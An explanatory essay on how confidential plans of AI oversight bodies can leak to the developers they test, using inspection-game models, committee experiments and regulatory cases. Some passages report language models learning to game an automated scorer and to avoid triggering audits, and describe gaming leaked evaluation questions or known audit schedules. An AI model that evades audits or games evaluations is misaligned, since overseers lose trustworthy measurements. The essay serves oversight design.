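# Information leakage from oversight bodies to the AI developers they oversee

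## Who oversees AI developers and what can leak to them

A food company with four plants hears from a friend at the health inspectorate that inspectors will visit its northern plant next Tuesday. Over the weekend, it moves its best crew and newest equipment there. The inspectors would have closed the other three plants if they had seen them, but they visit only the northern one and write a good report on the company.

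The inspectors' observations on the Tuesday were accurate, but they drew the wrong conclusions from them about the plants they had not seen. Most oversight depends on this kind of inference because no overseer can watch everything, and the inference is less reliable if the people being inspected know where the overseer will look. Banks, auditors and courts have long dealt with this problem. It is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where governments only began setting up institutes to test the most capable models in 2023.

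An *oversight body* is any group that tests, inspects or decides about a developer, whether a regulator, a government institute, an outside evaluator or a board. The *overseen party* is the company or person whose conduct that body judges. A *leak* is an unauthorised disclosure of the body's confidential information, deliberate or careless. A *backchannel* is an informal, unrecorded route by which an overseen party learns what an oversight body is thinking or planning. Much of what it carries may be harmless gossip, so the existence of a backchannel shows only that a leak could happen, not that one did. *Predecisional information* concerns a decision that the body has not yet made or announced, and includes drafts, votes, timing and test plans. *Advance notice* is knowledge of an inspection or decision before it happens, and it can be lawful. A *counter-move* is what the overseen party does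 with advance notice to change the outcome or reduce its effect. In the example, the friendship was the backchannel, the tip was the leak, and the weekend's work was the counter-move.

### Four kinds of information

How much harm a leak does depends on what is leaked. An oversight body holds information about its criteria, the choice and timing of its inspections, the state of its deliberations, and its draft decision. Each kind of information lets the developer do something different.

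An oversight body's criteria of judgement are the standard it applies and the questions or tasks it uses to apply that standard. The standard usually ought to be public, since nobody can comply with a rule they have never seen, but leaked questions can spoil a test. For example, an evaluator might ask a model two hundred questions to find out whether it will help someone make a pathogen. A developer that has the list can train the model to refuse those questions, and the model may still answer others that are not on the list. The counter-move here is to prepare only for the test. An engineer who finds the list in a shared folder and uses it in good faith to make the model safer spoils the measurement just as much. A *held-out test* is an evaluation whose questions or tasks the evaluator keeps from the developer so that nobody can prepare the model for them.

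A company that learns what inspectors will examine, and when, can repair or hide the evidence beforehand, sometimes with little effort. Suppose a company holds 100 records, 20 of them faulty, and an inspector draws five at random. The inspector has about a 68% chance of drawing at least one faulty record. If the company learns in advance which five will be drawn, it only has to repair the faulty ones among them, which on average means one record. The inspector then finds nothing, and about 19 faulty records remain. Similarly, an AI developer that knew which internal system the inspectors would ask about, and in which week, could pause the system or let its logs expire.

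The state of a deliberation means which way each member leans. If two members of a panel of five want to restrict a model, two do not, and the fifth is unsure, a developer that knows this knows whom to lobby. If it has also heard what troubles the fifth member, it knows what to say. Lobbying may be legal where the body accepts submissions, but the leak lets one side address a doubt that the other side does not know about.

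Finally, a leaked draft decision lets the overseen party act before the decision binds it. A company that expects a fine can move money or go to court early. AI developers have another option that few other industries have. A developer that learned of a coming order to keep a model off the market could publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. An order issued a week later would bind the developer but would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

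These leaks also differ in how long the damage lasts. If an inspection date leaks and the inspectorate finds out in time, it can easily change the date. Once a test question has reached the developer, it is of doubtful use for testing that model or its successors, and specialists may need months to write a good replacement.

### Disclosures and guesses that are not leaks to the overseen party

A developer may also learn something from a leak to the press, but the oversight body learns of the leak too and can then change its plan. A private leak is worse in this respect because the body carries on as if the plan were still secret. The motives also differ, since an official who goes to a newspaper often wants to embarrass the body or stop a decision, and may not want to help the company.

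Whistleblowers usually pass information from inside a company to its overseer, not from the overseer to the company. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. An official who reports wrongdoing within an oversight body, for instance to a legislature, is also a whistleblower, and neither kind of whistleblower is giving the overseen party a head start.

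Oversight bodies also share a good deal of information with developers on purpose. The American standards agency NIST is taking public comment until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives to the person using it. Developers and their critics can both read the draft and object to it. In a lawful consultation like this one, everyone gets the same document at the same time. It would have been a leak if one company had obtained the draft a month earlier.

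Fairness requires overseers to give lawful notice to the party they oversee. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send a model provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before fining it. The provider can use those days for countermoves, a drawback the drafters accepted to protect the right to be heard. Because this notice is lawful, a developer that uses it this way is not benefiting from a leak.

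A developer can also correctly guess what an oversight body will do without receiving a leak. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler. A provider could have had its papers in order that August without an informant, because the law had fixed the date of the new powers long before. A guess based on a predictable routine allows the same countermeasures as a leak, but the body has to prevent it by varying its routine, since tighter secrecy has no effect. Guesses also make leaks harder to identify, because a company that seems suspiciously well prepared may have received a leak, guessed correctly, been given lawful notice, or simply been well run.

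### The bodies that oversee frontier developers in late 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The bodies that oversee them have very unequal powers, and the decisions each body can make largely determine what it needs to keep secret from developers.

In the United States, the testing body is a small unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that there is concern about its independence from the White House. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate under its new name. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and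 leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. MeriTalk reported testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISI cannot block a release. Just Security pointed out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models created no mandatory licence or preclearance, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The centre seems to have tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

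CAISI has to protect its test questions, its unpublished results, and what each developer tells it about products that would interest rivals. Other officials hold the most valuable predecisional information, which is about whether the government will act. CAISI's mandate also makes it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, so its staff talk to developers constantly. This contact creates opportunities for leaks but is not evidence that any have occurred.

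Secrecy in American AI oversight is not always directed at the companies being overseen. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Since a company can hardly volunteer for terms it has not seen, the secrecy presumably shuts out the public, and perhaps smaller developers, more than the companies under test.

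The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for capabilities and misuse risk. It too lacks direct regulatory powers, though Transformer credits it with more influence across its government than the American centre has. Its access to models depends on consent, which proved fragile in autumn 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

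Telling developers what it finds is part of the institute's work, so sharing those findings is not a leak. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list vulnerabilities the institute discovered. The institute does have to withhold its advice to ministers and any test material it plans to reuse. This is harder because it needs a developer's consent to run a test, and the developer can ask what the test will involve before agreeing.

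The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three government bodies with legal force. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty of the most advanced developers to address risks such as cyberattack and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This power leaves a developer less time to act on a leaked draft.

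A body with these powers holds all four kinds of information, and the developer receives some of it by law. Under Article 92 of the Act, a request for access to a model must give its purpose, reasons and deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. The provider may also comment on the independence of outside experts the Commission appoints, so it can learn who they are. The developer therefore always has some warning of an evaluation with compulsory access. The AI Office must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model, so officials outside the Commission may know of a plan before the developer does.

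An evaluator who sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers leaves a record of them there, so the test can leak without an informant. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could track its access, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation demand it. The provider cannot see internal documents, even after it receives the preliminary findings and gains access to the file. Unredacted documents from that file go only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whose names the Commission has in advance. This is an *access list*, the named people who may see a confidential document or plan. Article 78 of the Act adds a general duty of confidentiality, which covers the effective conduct of inspections, investigations and audits as well as companies' trade secrets.

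Outside evaluators are private organisations that test models by agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, is among the best known. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such groups, and that there are many questions about the field's independence. An evaluator decides what to conclude and, within the terms of its agreement, what to publish, but it cannot stop a release. Its main secrets are its held-out tasks and how it scores them, and it often has to run those tasks on the developer's equipment.

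A company's board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive and can hold back a product, powers that CAISI and METR lack. But the chief executive often sits on the board and is then entitled to see its papers and hear its discussions. If such a board is considering dismissing the chief executive, it has to keep the plan from one of its own members. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise how a company uses its most advanced systems internally. Its members would see risks that outsiders miss, but they would work beside the people whose plans they judge.

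### Why central banks, regulators and juries are the comparison cases

A successful leak to an overseen party leaves little trace beyond a good test result, so direct evidence of leaks is scarce in every field. It is even scarcer in AI because there are few oversight bodies and they are new. Older institutions in other fields have had time to accumulate court cases, statistics and rules.

Central banks offer the best data on leaks. Their committees set interest rates at meetings whose dates are public, and anyone who learns the result early can trade on it, so a leak may show up in market prices within minutes. However, central banks aren't evaluating the traders. A trader can profit from a leaked decision without changing it, whereas an AI developer that learns of a test can change what the test measures.

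Regulators that inspect companies are the closest match to the bodies that oversee AI developers. In the best-documented leak from such a regulator, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that their regulator planned to inspect. These regulators can generally compel a company to open its files, whereas CAISI and the UK institute have to ask, and asking reveals some information to the developer.

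Juries are also worth studying because the law has long kept their deliberations secret from the parties whose cases they decide. But jurors hear only one case, and courts pick people who have no ties to either side. Jurors will probably never meet the parties again, whereas the staff of an AI oversight body deal with the same few developers year after year and may later apply to them for jobs.

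## Formal models of inspection when the plan may leak

An inspector who can check only part of a company's work has to choose what to check, and the company has to choose how much of the work to do properly. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

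If a company always complied, inspections would waste money, but if the inspector stopped coming, the company would stop complying. In the simple version of this game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a violator loses 1 if the inspector comes and gains 2 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, both sides act at random, so some violations always continue. The inspector can do better by announcing the odds of an inspection in advance and committing to them. If the odds are high enough, the company complies. The inspector then only needs to keep secret whether the random draw has called for an inspection.

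Spreading visits over time creates a further difficulty, because the company can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises a game that goes back to the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which the company can violate freely once the inspector has made the last visit. Suppose there are two periods and one visit, and the fine equals the gain from one violation. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability one third. The company can then expect to gain a third of what a violation is worth, whichever period it picks. If somebody tells it when the visit will be, it gains the full amount.

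### Ten duties and a leaked list

Suppose a company has ten duties, each of which costs 1 to meet. The inspector checks two at random and fines the company 6 for each of those it has not met. Skipping a duty saves 1 but brings an expected fine of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the company meets all ten.

The list of two duties now leaks with probability L, after the company has decided what to skip but early enough for it to repair the skipped duties on the list. A late repair costs 1, the same as doing the work on time. A skipped duty on the list therefore costs the company 6 without a leak and 1 with one, or 6 − 5L on average. Each duty has a 20% chance of being on the list, so skipping it costs 0.2 × (6 − 5L) = 1.2 − L on average. If L exceeds 0.2, this is less than the 1 it costs to do the duty, and because the duties are all alike, the company skips all ten.

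So an informant who delivers the list one time in four is enough to end compliance, because the company decides whether to comply before it knows if the informant will succeed.

If the list leaks only some of the time, the inspector still gets some evidence. When the probability of a leak, L, is 0.3, the list stays secret in 70% of rounds, and in those rounds the inspector finds both duties unmet and collects 12. If the leak is certain, the company repairs only the two duties on the list, spending 2 instead of 10. The other eight remain unmet, but the inspector's file looks the same as that of a company that has met all ten.

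A third inspection makes the scheme much more robust to leaks. Skipping a duty then costs 0.3 × (6 − 5L) = 1.8 − 1.5L, so the company complies until L passes about 0.53. A fourth inspection raises this threshold to 0.7. Higher fines also help. With two inspections and a fine of 12, the threshold is about 0.64. But if the plan is certain to leak, no fine works, because the company never has to pay it.

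Since Gary Becker began the modern study of optimal penalties in 1968, economists have often treated the probability of a fine and its size as interchangeable. In the example, one inspection with a fine of 12, two with a fine of 6, and six with a fine of 2 all give an expected fine of 1.2, but their leak thresholds are about 0.18, 0.20 and 0.33. A company that repairs a duty in time saves 11 when the fine is 12 but only 1 when it is 2, so the leak is worth less to it when fines are small and frequent.

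*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking for a different reason. In its experiments, language models learned to please an automated scorer, and a more trustworthy scorer occasionally audited them. At a fixed expected fine, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Nothing leaked in these experiments, so they support frequent inspection in general but don't test the thresholds above.

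### How much a partial leak reveals

The company may learn only part of the list. Suppose it hears, before deciding what to skip, that the inspector will check duty 4. That leaves one inspection for the other nine duties, so each has a one-in-nine chance of being checked and an expected fine of about 0.67. The company meets duty 4 and skips the rest, so leaking half the list does as much damage as leaking all of it.

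*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem for a defender who has fewer guards than targets and posts them at random. In earlier models, the attacker knew how often each target was guarded but not where the guards were on the day. In this paper, the attacker can also see whether one particular target is guarded. The paper considers both a target that leaks by chance, with a probability that experts estimate, and one that the attacker chooses to watch.

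Their example has four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. If the attacker strikes target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 if it is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. Without a leak, the defender does best to guard targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. The defender's expected result is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

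Now suppose the attacker can see target 1. The defender's expected result depends on how it pairs the guards:

| How the defender posts the two guards | Expected result if target 1 leaks |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 together | −4/3 |
| All six possible pairs, with each target guarded as often as before | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, with the other guard at target 2 five times in nine and at 3 or 4 twice in nine each | −1/3 |

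When the guards always go out in the same pairs, an attacker who sees whether target 1 is guarded can work out where all the guards are. Mixing the pairs means the attacker learns less. If target 1 always has a guard, the attacker learns nothing by watching it, and Xu and colleagues proved that the last plan in the table is optimal for this leak. But that plan's expected result is −1/3 even when nothing leaks, whereas the six-pair plan's is 0. By simple arithmetic, the last plan beats the six-pair plan only if the chance of a leak is above 3/8.

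To find the best plan for a given chance of leakage, Xu and colleagues wrote the problem as a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The programme includes the probability that the defender guards both targets in each pair, because this determines what an attacker who sees one target can learn about the other. They assumed that the attacker will strike wherever the defender does worst, given what the attacker has seen, and weighted each case by its probability. The calculation is hard because there are so many possible postings (184,756 for twenty targets and ten guards). They proved that a key step is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The calculation is manageable if only a few known targets can leak.

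If information about any target might leak, one suggestion is to guard each target as often as before but make the combinations of guarded targets as random as possible. The methods were tested on simulated games and on data from checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. With the optimal plan, the loss from a leak was about half the loss under conventional planning in the simulations, and about 65% of it on the airport data.

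The same idea applies to the ten duties. The inspector could give each duty an independent 20% chance of a check instead of drawing exactly two. A company that hears about duty 4 then learns nothing about the other nine, each of which still carries an expected fine of 1.2, so it keeps meeting them. However, the inspector's workload would be uneven, and in about 11% of rounds it would check nothing. An AI evaluator with only enough staff to examine two risk areas can't easily do this. A developer that hears the evaluator has just hired three virologists learns something about the biology tests and about how little time will be left for everything else.

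### When an inspector should publish the list

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) showed that an inspector is sometimes better off announcing what it will check. The working-paper version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), makes the argument with the example of G police officers on Z miles of road, where each officer can patrol one mile. A driver gains V from each mile of speeding and pays a fine of K if caught.

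If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine per mile is KG/Z. Drivers obey everywhere if this is more than V and speed everywhere if it is less. If the police announce their positions, drivers obey on the G patrolled miles, provided K is larger than V, and speed on the rest. Announcing is therefore better when KG/Z < V < K. In this case the fine would deter a driver who was sure of being caught, but there are too few police to deter speeding across the whole road by keeping their positions secret.

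With two inspections, the company meets all ten of its duties if the inspector keeps the list of duties to be checked secret, but only two if the inspector publishes it. With one inspection, the expected fine under secrecy is 0.6 and the company meets none of its duties, whereas if the inspector publishes the one duty to be checked, the company meets that duty.

The inspector can do better still by publishing a shortlist. If it announces that it will check one of five named duties but not which one, breaching any of the five carries an expected fine of 6/5 = 1.2, so the company meets all five. Lazear's general model allows for such intermediate policies, and Lazear gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico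 and Todd, 2005) reaches the related result that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate their effort in occasional crackdowns.

A leak from a weak inspector can do harm because the inspector will read too much into a good result. Unaware that the list has leaked, the inspector still believes that the sample was random and will vouch for all ten duties. An inspector who had published the list would know that the result applied only to the duties on it.

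Lazear's argument is about incentives, and he says in a footnote that it leaves aside the use of tests to provide information. Evidence he cites from schools shows why this matters. When a group of students switched from one standardised test to another, their scores fell at first and then rose over the years, but when they took the old test again, they did worse than before. They seem to have learned what each test happened to ask, so their rising scores partly measured familiarity with the test.

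This limits how far Lazear's result applies to the bodies that oversee AI. Under that result, weak inspectors should announce their checks, but announcing improves behaviour only if failing a known check is worse for the developer than passing it. The American and British testing institutes resemble weak inspectors because they inspect little and cannot fine anyone, but a developer that ignores them may lose very little. The institutes also test mainly to find out what a model can do, and a published question is a poor test of that. The case for publishing the general standard that a developer has to meet is stronger. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies automated decisions such as credit scoring, where applicants who don't know the rule try to learn it and game it anyway. It gives a condition under which hiding the rule makes the decisions less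 accurate.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that uses inspections both to motivate a firm and to learn about its quality. Random inspections are best for motivating the firm, and reviews at fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants to learn. The model assumes that an inspection fully reveals the firm's true quality, which the firm can influence through effort but cannot fake on the day. A developer that has seen the test questions can make a model look safer than it is, so the result about fixed dates doesn't apply to it and doesn't show that an AI evaluator can safely let a date leak.

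### Developers that train and release models repeatedly

The ten-duty example takes L as a known number. In practice the company acts on its own estimate of L, which may be wrong, and the inspector must guess that estimate. A company may therefore comply less when the inspecting body has a reputation for leaking, even if the body leaks nothing. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, doubted that defenders would often have a good estimate, since a defender who knew which target was leaking could probably have fixed the leak. They found that planning around an inaccurate estimate can do more harm than ignoring leaks. An attacker can also invent a leak so that the defender moves guards to the wrong place. Highly random plans performed better in both situations.

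L also depends on what the company does. In the example, a fully reliable informant saves the company 8 per round, so the company has a reason to look for one. Lazear observed that people have little reason to find out how they will be monitored when penalties are low, and more reason as the stakes rise. A larger fine therefore strengthens deterrence but also makes inside information more valuable. The source of the leak has motives too. The committee models of Fehrler and Hahn and of Vissing-Jorgensen treat leaking as a choice by members of the deciding body.

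Repeated inspections let the overseen party learn the routine. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi studied American nursing homes, where inspections are usually unannounced but follow a fairly regular schedule. The homes relaxed after an inspection and increased their effort as the next one approached, and patient survival followed the same pattern. The homes could do this without a leak, but a leaked date would let them wait even longer before increasing their effort.

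Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports on its system over twelve rounds, four of which an auditor checks. In any round, the company can overstate its results by five percentage points. When it knows which rounds the auditor will check, it reports honestly in those and overstates in the other eight, and the auditor doesn't catch it in any of the 30 runs. When the schedule is secret, the company either overstates in every round or guesses which rounds to be honest in. The auditor catches both strategies in every run, on average around the second or third round.

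Another simulated auditor started with two checks and moved to checking every round after finding a large enough discrepancy. Against a company that knew the dates of the two checks, this did worse than four checks on a fixed schedule. The company was honest on both dates, so the auditor never became suspicious, and the company could overstate in ten rounds instead of eight. An overseer that uses earlier inspections to decide where to look next is therefore especially exposed if the dates of the early ones leak. The simulated company doesn't weigh the consequences of overstating or react to being caught, so these results show what a company could do if it knew the schedule, but not how often real companies would do it.

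Some of the learning may happen inside the AI system. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also tested audits that were triggered whenever two automated scorers disagreed by more than a set amount. After training, the estimated excess of model answers just below the trigger was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from 0.1% to 7.5%, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had taught the model to avoid triggering audits.

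The risk of a leak also accumulates over successive releases if an evaluator reuses its test questions. If the questions have a 10% chance of leaking at each release, the chance that the developer has them is 19% after two releases and 27% after three. It passes the 0.2 threshold from the ten-duty example at the third release. Drawing new questions for each release would keep the risk at 10%. Repeated testing also has some advantages for the evaluator, which can retest a released model with new questions to see whether the earlier result holds up.

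How much this matters depends on the price of late repair, which the example set at 1. If it were 4, two inspections would be enough to keep the company honest until L reached 0.5. At 5 or more, even a leak that was certain to happen would make no difference. Some of an AI developer's failings are expensive to repair at short notice. A company that has neglected the security of its model weights for a year can't fix that in a weekend, and removing a dangerous ability from a finished model may take a lot of new training.

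Training a model to refuse a list of known questions is much cheaper. A developer that is about to train its next model anyway can add the leaked questions to the training data at almost no cost. If late repair is free, the threshold in the example falls from 0.2 to about 0.17.

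## Experiments on leak-prone committees and announced inspections

In the inspection models above, the inspector is one person trying to keep a secret from a company. But most oversight bodies decide by committee, and members who expect a colleague to leak may stop telling each other what they know. *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2023) models such a committee and tests the model on students in a laboratory. Fehrler and Hahn's 2020 working paper describes the game and the results in detail.

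### How a possible leak becomes a veto

One of their examples is a free-trade agreement in a country with two private industries, farming and manufacturing, and a public sector. With probability 1 − q, the agreement costs all three groups K each. With probability q/2, farming gains B and manufacturing loses C, and with probability q/2 the reverse happens. B is larger than C, so the country gains whenever one industry does, and the public sector receives half of B − C. On these odds alone, the agreement isn't worth signing, because ½q(B − C) is less than (1 − q)K.

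Each of the three groups sends an expert to an advisory committee. With probability p, each expert finds out what the agreement would do. Experts who know can prove it to their colleagues or keep quiet, but they cannot lie. The three then vote, and the majority's view becomes the committee's recommendation. Two other people, a farmer and a manufacturer, make the decision and must both agree.

Fehrler and Hahn compared three regimes. Under secrecy, the two decision-makers see only the recommendation. Under transparency, they also see what the experts revealed and how each one voted. Under secrecy with possible leaks, the meeting is confidential, but afterwards any expert who knows the truth can pass it anonymously to both decision-makers. Leaking reduces the leaker's payoff by l and the other experts' payoffs by a smaller amount, which represents the committee's loss of prestige.

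Suppose the agreement would benefit farming. Under secrecy, the farming expert shows her colleagues the proof, she and the public-sector expert vote yes, and the committee recommends the agreement. The manufacturer signs because, as far as he can tell, his industry is as likely to gain B as to lose C. He would refuse if he knew that farming would benefit, and the farmer would refuse if she knew that manufacturing would. A project therefore always fails once the decision-makers know who will lose by it. The losing industry's expert can block the project by leaking, and she will do so as long as she would lose less by leaking than from the project (l < C). The model assumes that the winners cannot compensate the losers, though a real government might find a way to compensate the manufacturers.

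When leaks are possible, the farming expert has no reason to share her good news, since the manufacturing expert could leak it. The public-sector expert keeps quiet for the same reason. If the manufacturing expert has found out for herself, she shares it to show the others that she could leak. They then vote against the agreement because recommending it would only provoke a leak, so in the model's equilibrium nobody leaks.

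When p is one half and the expected benefits are high enough for uninformed experts to vote yes, every beneficial agreement passes under secrecy. With possible leaks, a beneficial agreement fails whenever the losing industry's expert is informed, which is half the time. Harmful agreements pass one time in eight under both regimes, when none of the experts is informed. The threat of leaks therefore stops half of the beneficial agreements and no more of the harmful ones, which is what Fehrler and Hahn mean by a bias to the status quo. Their model predicts the same outcomes for a secret committee that might leak as for one that publishes everything.

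### What happened in the laboratory

Ninety subjects played under each regime, in groups of three experts and two decision-makors that changed every round. They played three practice rounds and then 20 more. Experts learned the truth with probability 0.5, the chance of a beneficial project was 0.8, and a harmful project cost everyone 27 points. Beneficial projects were very good in ten of the 20 rounds (B = 15, C = 5) and barely worth having in the other ten (B = 12, C = 10). A leak cost the leaker 2 points and the other experts 1 each. Each point was worth 20 cents if the computer later picked that round for payment, so an expert could spend 40 cents on a leak to avoid losing €1 or €2.

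| | Secrecy | Possible leaks | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' information about beneficial projects that they shared | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| Beneficial projects adopted after experts had shared information | 53% | 19% | 6% |
| All projects adopted, B = 15 and C = 5 | 59% | 29% | 18% |
| All projects adopted, B = 12 and C = 10 | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| Welfare in points, B = 15 and C = 5 | 4.49 | 1.74 | 1.29 |
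| Welfare in points, B = 12 and C = 10 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

The status-quo bias was large. When the good projects were very good, groups adopted 106 of 180 projects under secrecy and 53 of 180 when experts could leak. Welfare was also significantly lower with leaks. When the good projects were barely worth having, the welfare differences were too small to distinguish from chance, presumably because little is lost when such a project is rejected. These welfare figures leave out what the leaks cost the experts. Including that cost lowers the 1.74 to 0.19.

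The model predicts that the bias arises without any leaks, but there was at least one leak in almost half of the rounds. More than half of the experts who knew that a project would benefit their own side told the committee, even though keeping quiet would have raised the chance of adoption by 7 to 10 percentage points. Their opponents then leaked, though not always. When the committee recommended a project that an expert knew would hurt her side but help the others, a leak followed only about 60% of the time. Fehrler and Hahn suggest that some experts were reluctant to block a project that was good for the group.

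Experts with good news for their own side shared it 16 percentage points less often in the last five rounds of a scenario than in the first five, while the rate of leaking stayed the same. With more practice, they might have come closer to the silence the theory predicts. If a real committee has worked together for years without a leak, that record doesn't show whether its members are trustworthy or have learned to say little in front of each other.

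Contrary to the model's prediction of no difference, groups adopted more projects when leaks were possible than under transparency. Under transparency, decision-makers who didn't know the truth followed the vote of their own side's expert and ignored the other two, so the two decision-makers often disagreed. The rest of the pattern seems solid, and The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions?* notes that the journal replicated the empirical analysis. The number of leaks is less likely to hold outside the experiment, because leaking in the game was anonymous and cost 40 cents, while officials who leak can lose their careers. The best evidence on how real committees behave comes from central banks.

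### Who receives the leak, and what happens if nobody acts

In this experiment, the leaks go to decision-makers who can block the project, not to an overseen party such as an AI developer, which has no vote in the bodies that judge it. One real leak that Fehrler and Hahn describe is closer to the AI case. In April 2016, WikiLeaks published a conference call in which officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) discussed the Greek debt crisis. The call appeared to reveal that the IMF meant to leave the group of three institutions dealing with Greece. The Greek government demanded an explanation the same day, and the IMF stayed. The IMF may never have intended to leave, so the case is better evidence of how quickly an overseen party can react than of whether reacting works.

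The experts' silence may carry over to AI oversight, although the experiment did not test this. Suppose an evaluator wants to restrict a model and suspects that whatever she tells her colleagues will reach the developer. If she shares her evidence early, the developer could use the time to lobby or prepare a lawsuit, so she has a reason to hold it back until just before the vote. Her colleagues then have less time to check the evidence, and some of them may wrongly accept or reject it.

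If a status-quo bias also carried over, its effect would depend on what happens when the oversight body does nothing. This is an inference from the model, not a finding by Fehrler and Hahn. In the EU and the United States, a developer can generally release an AI model unless somebody stops it. The proposal before the committee is then a restriction, and a committee that fears leaks would allow some releases it would otherwise have restricted. The developer would benefit from that fear even if it never received a leak. If the law required approval before release, the same fear would hurt developers by keeping some useful models off the market.

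In an earlier experiment, Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, studied committees of two whose members wanted to look competent. When outsiders could watch the discussion, members were less willing to admit that they were unsure and found it harder to agree unanimously on a change. They missed more warranted changes but made fewer unwarranted ones, so an observed committee can be better for someone who mainly wants to avoid a wrong change. If models needed approval before release, a regulator that worries more about releasing a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one could accept this bias against change. If models were released unless the regulator intervened, the same bias would let more dangerous models through.

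The bias also depends on the unanimity rule. Suppose the public sector had a third seat among the decision-makers and two votes were enough. If a leak then showed that farming would gain and manufacturing would lose, it would no longer stop the agreement, because the farmer and the public-sector member would still vote for it. Fehrler and Hahn point out that the extra member makes no difference as long as the two industries keep their vetoes.

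### Surprise inspections of drug factories

To learn what an overseen party does with advance notice, researchers need to compare announced inspections with unannounced ones. Drug factory inspections allow this comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspects American factories unannounced, but it has given foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

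Some companies used the notice to avoid the inspection. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Warns Indian Firm for Impeding Inspection*, described a manufacturer that told the FDA its workers had gone on strike and blocked the entrance. The FDA cancelled its visit and later accused the company of inventing the strike.

In 2014, the FDA's India office began to replace long notice of inspections with short notice or none, as the journalist Eban (2019) describes in an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*. Until then, the companies had arranged the investigators' travel, hotel staff had passed on their itineraries, and executives at different companies had shared news in a WhatsApp group. Staff in the FDA's India office had also leaked information to the industry. Atul Agrawal, who ran the new programme, therefore booked travel through the US embassy.

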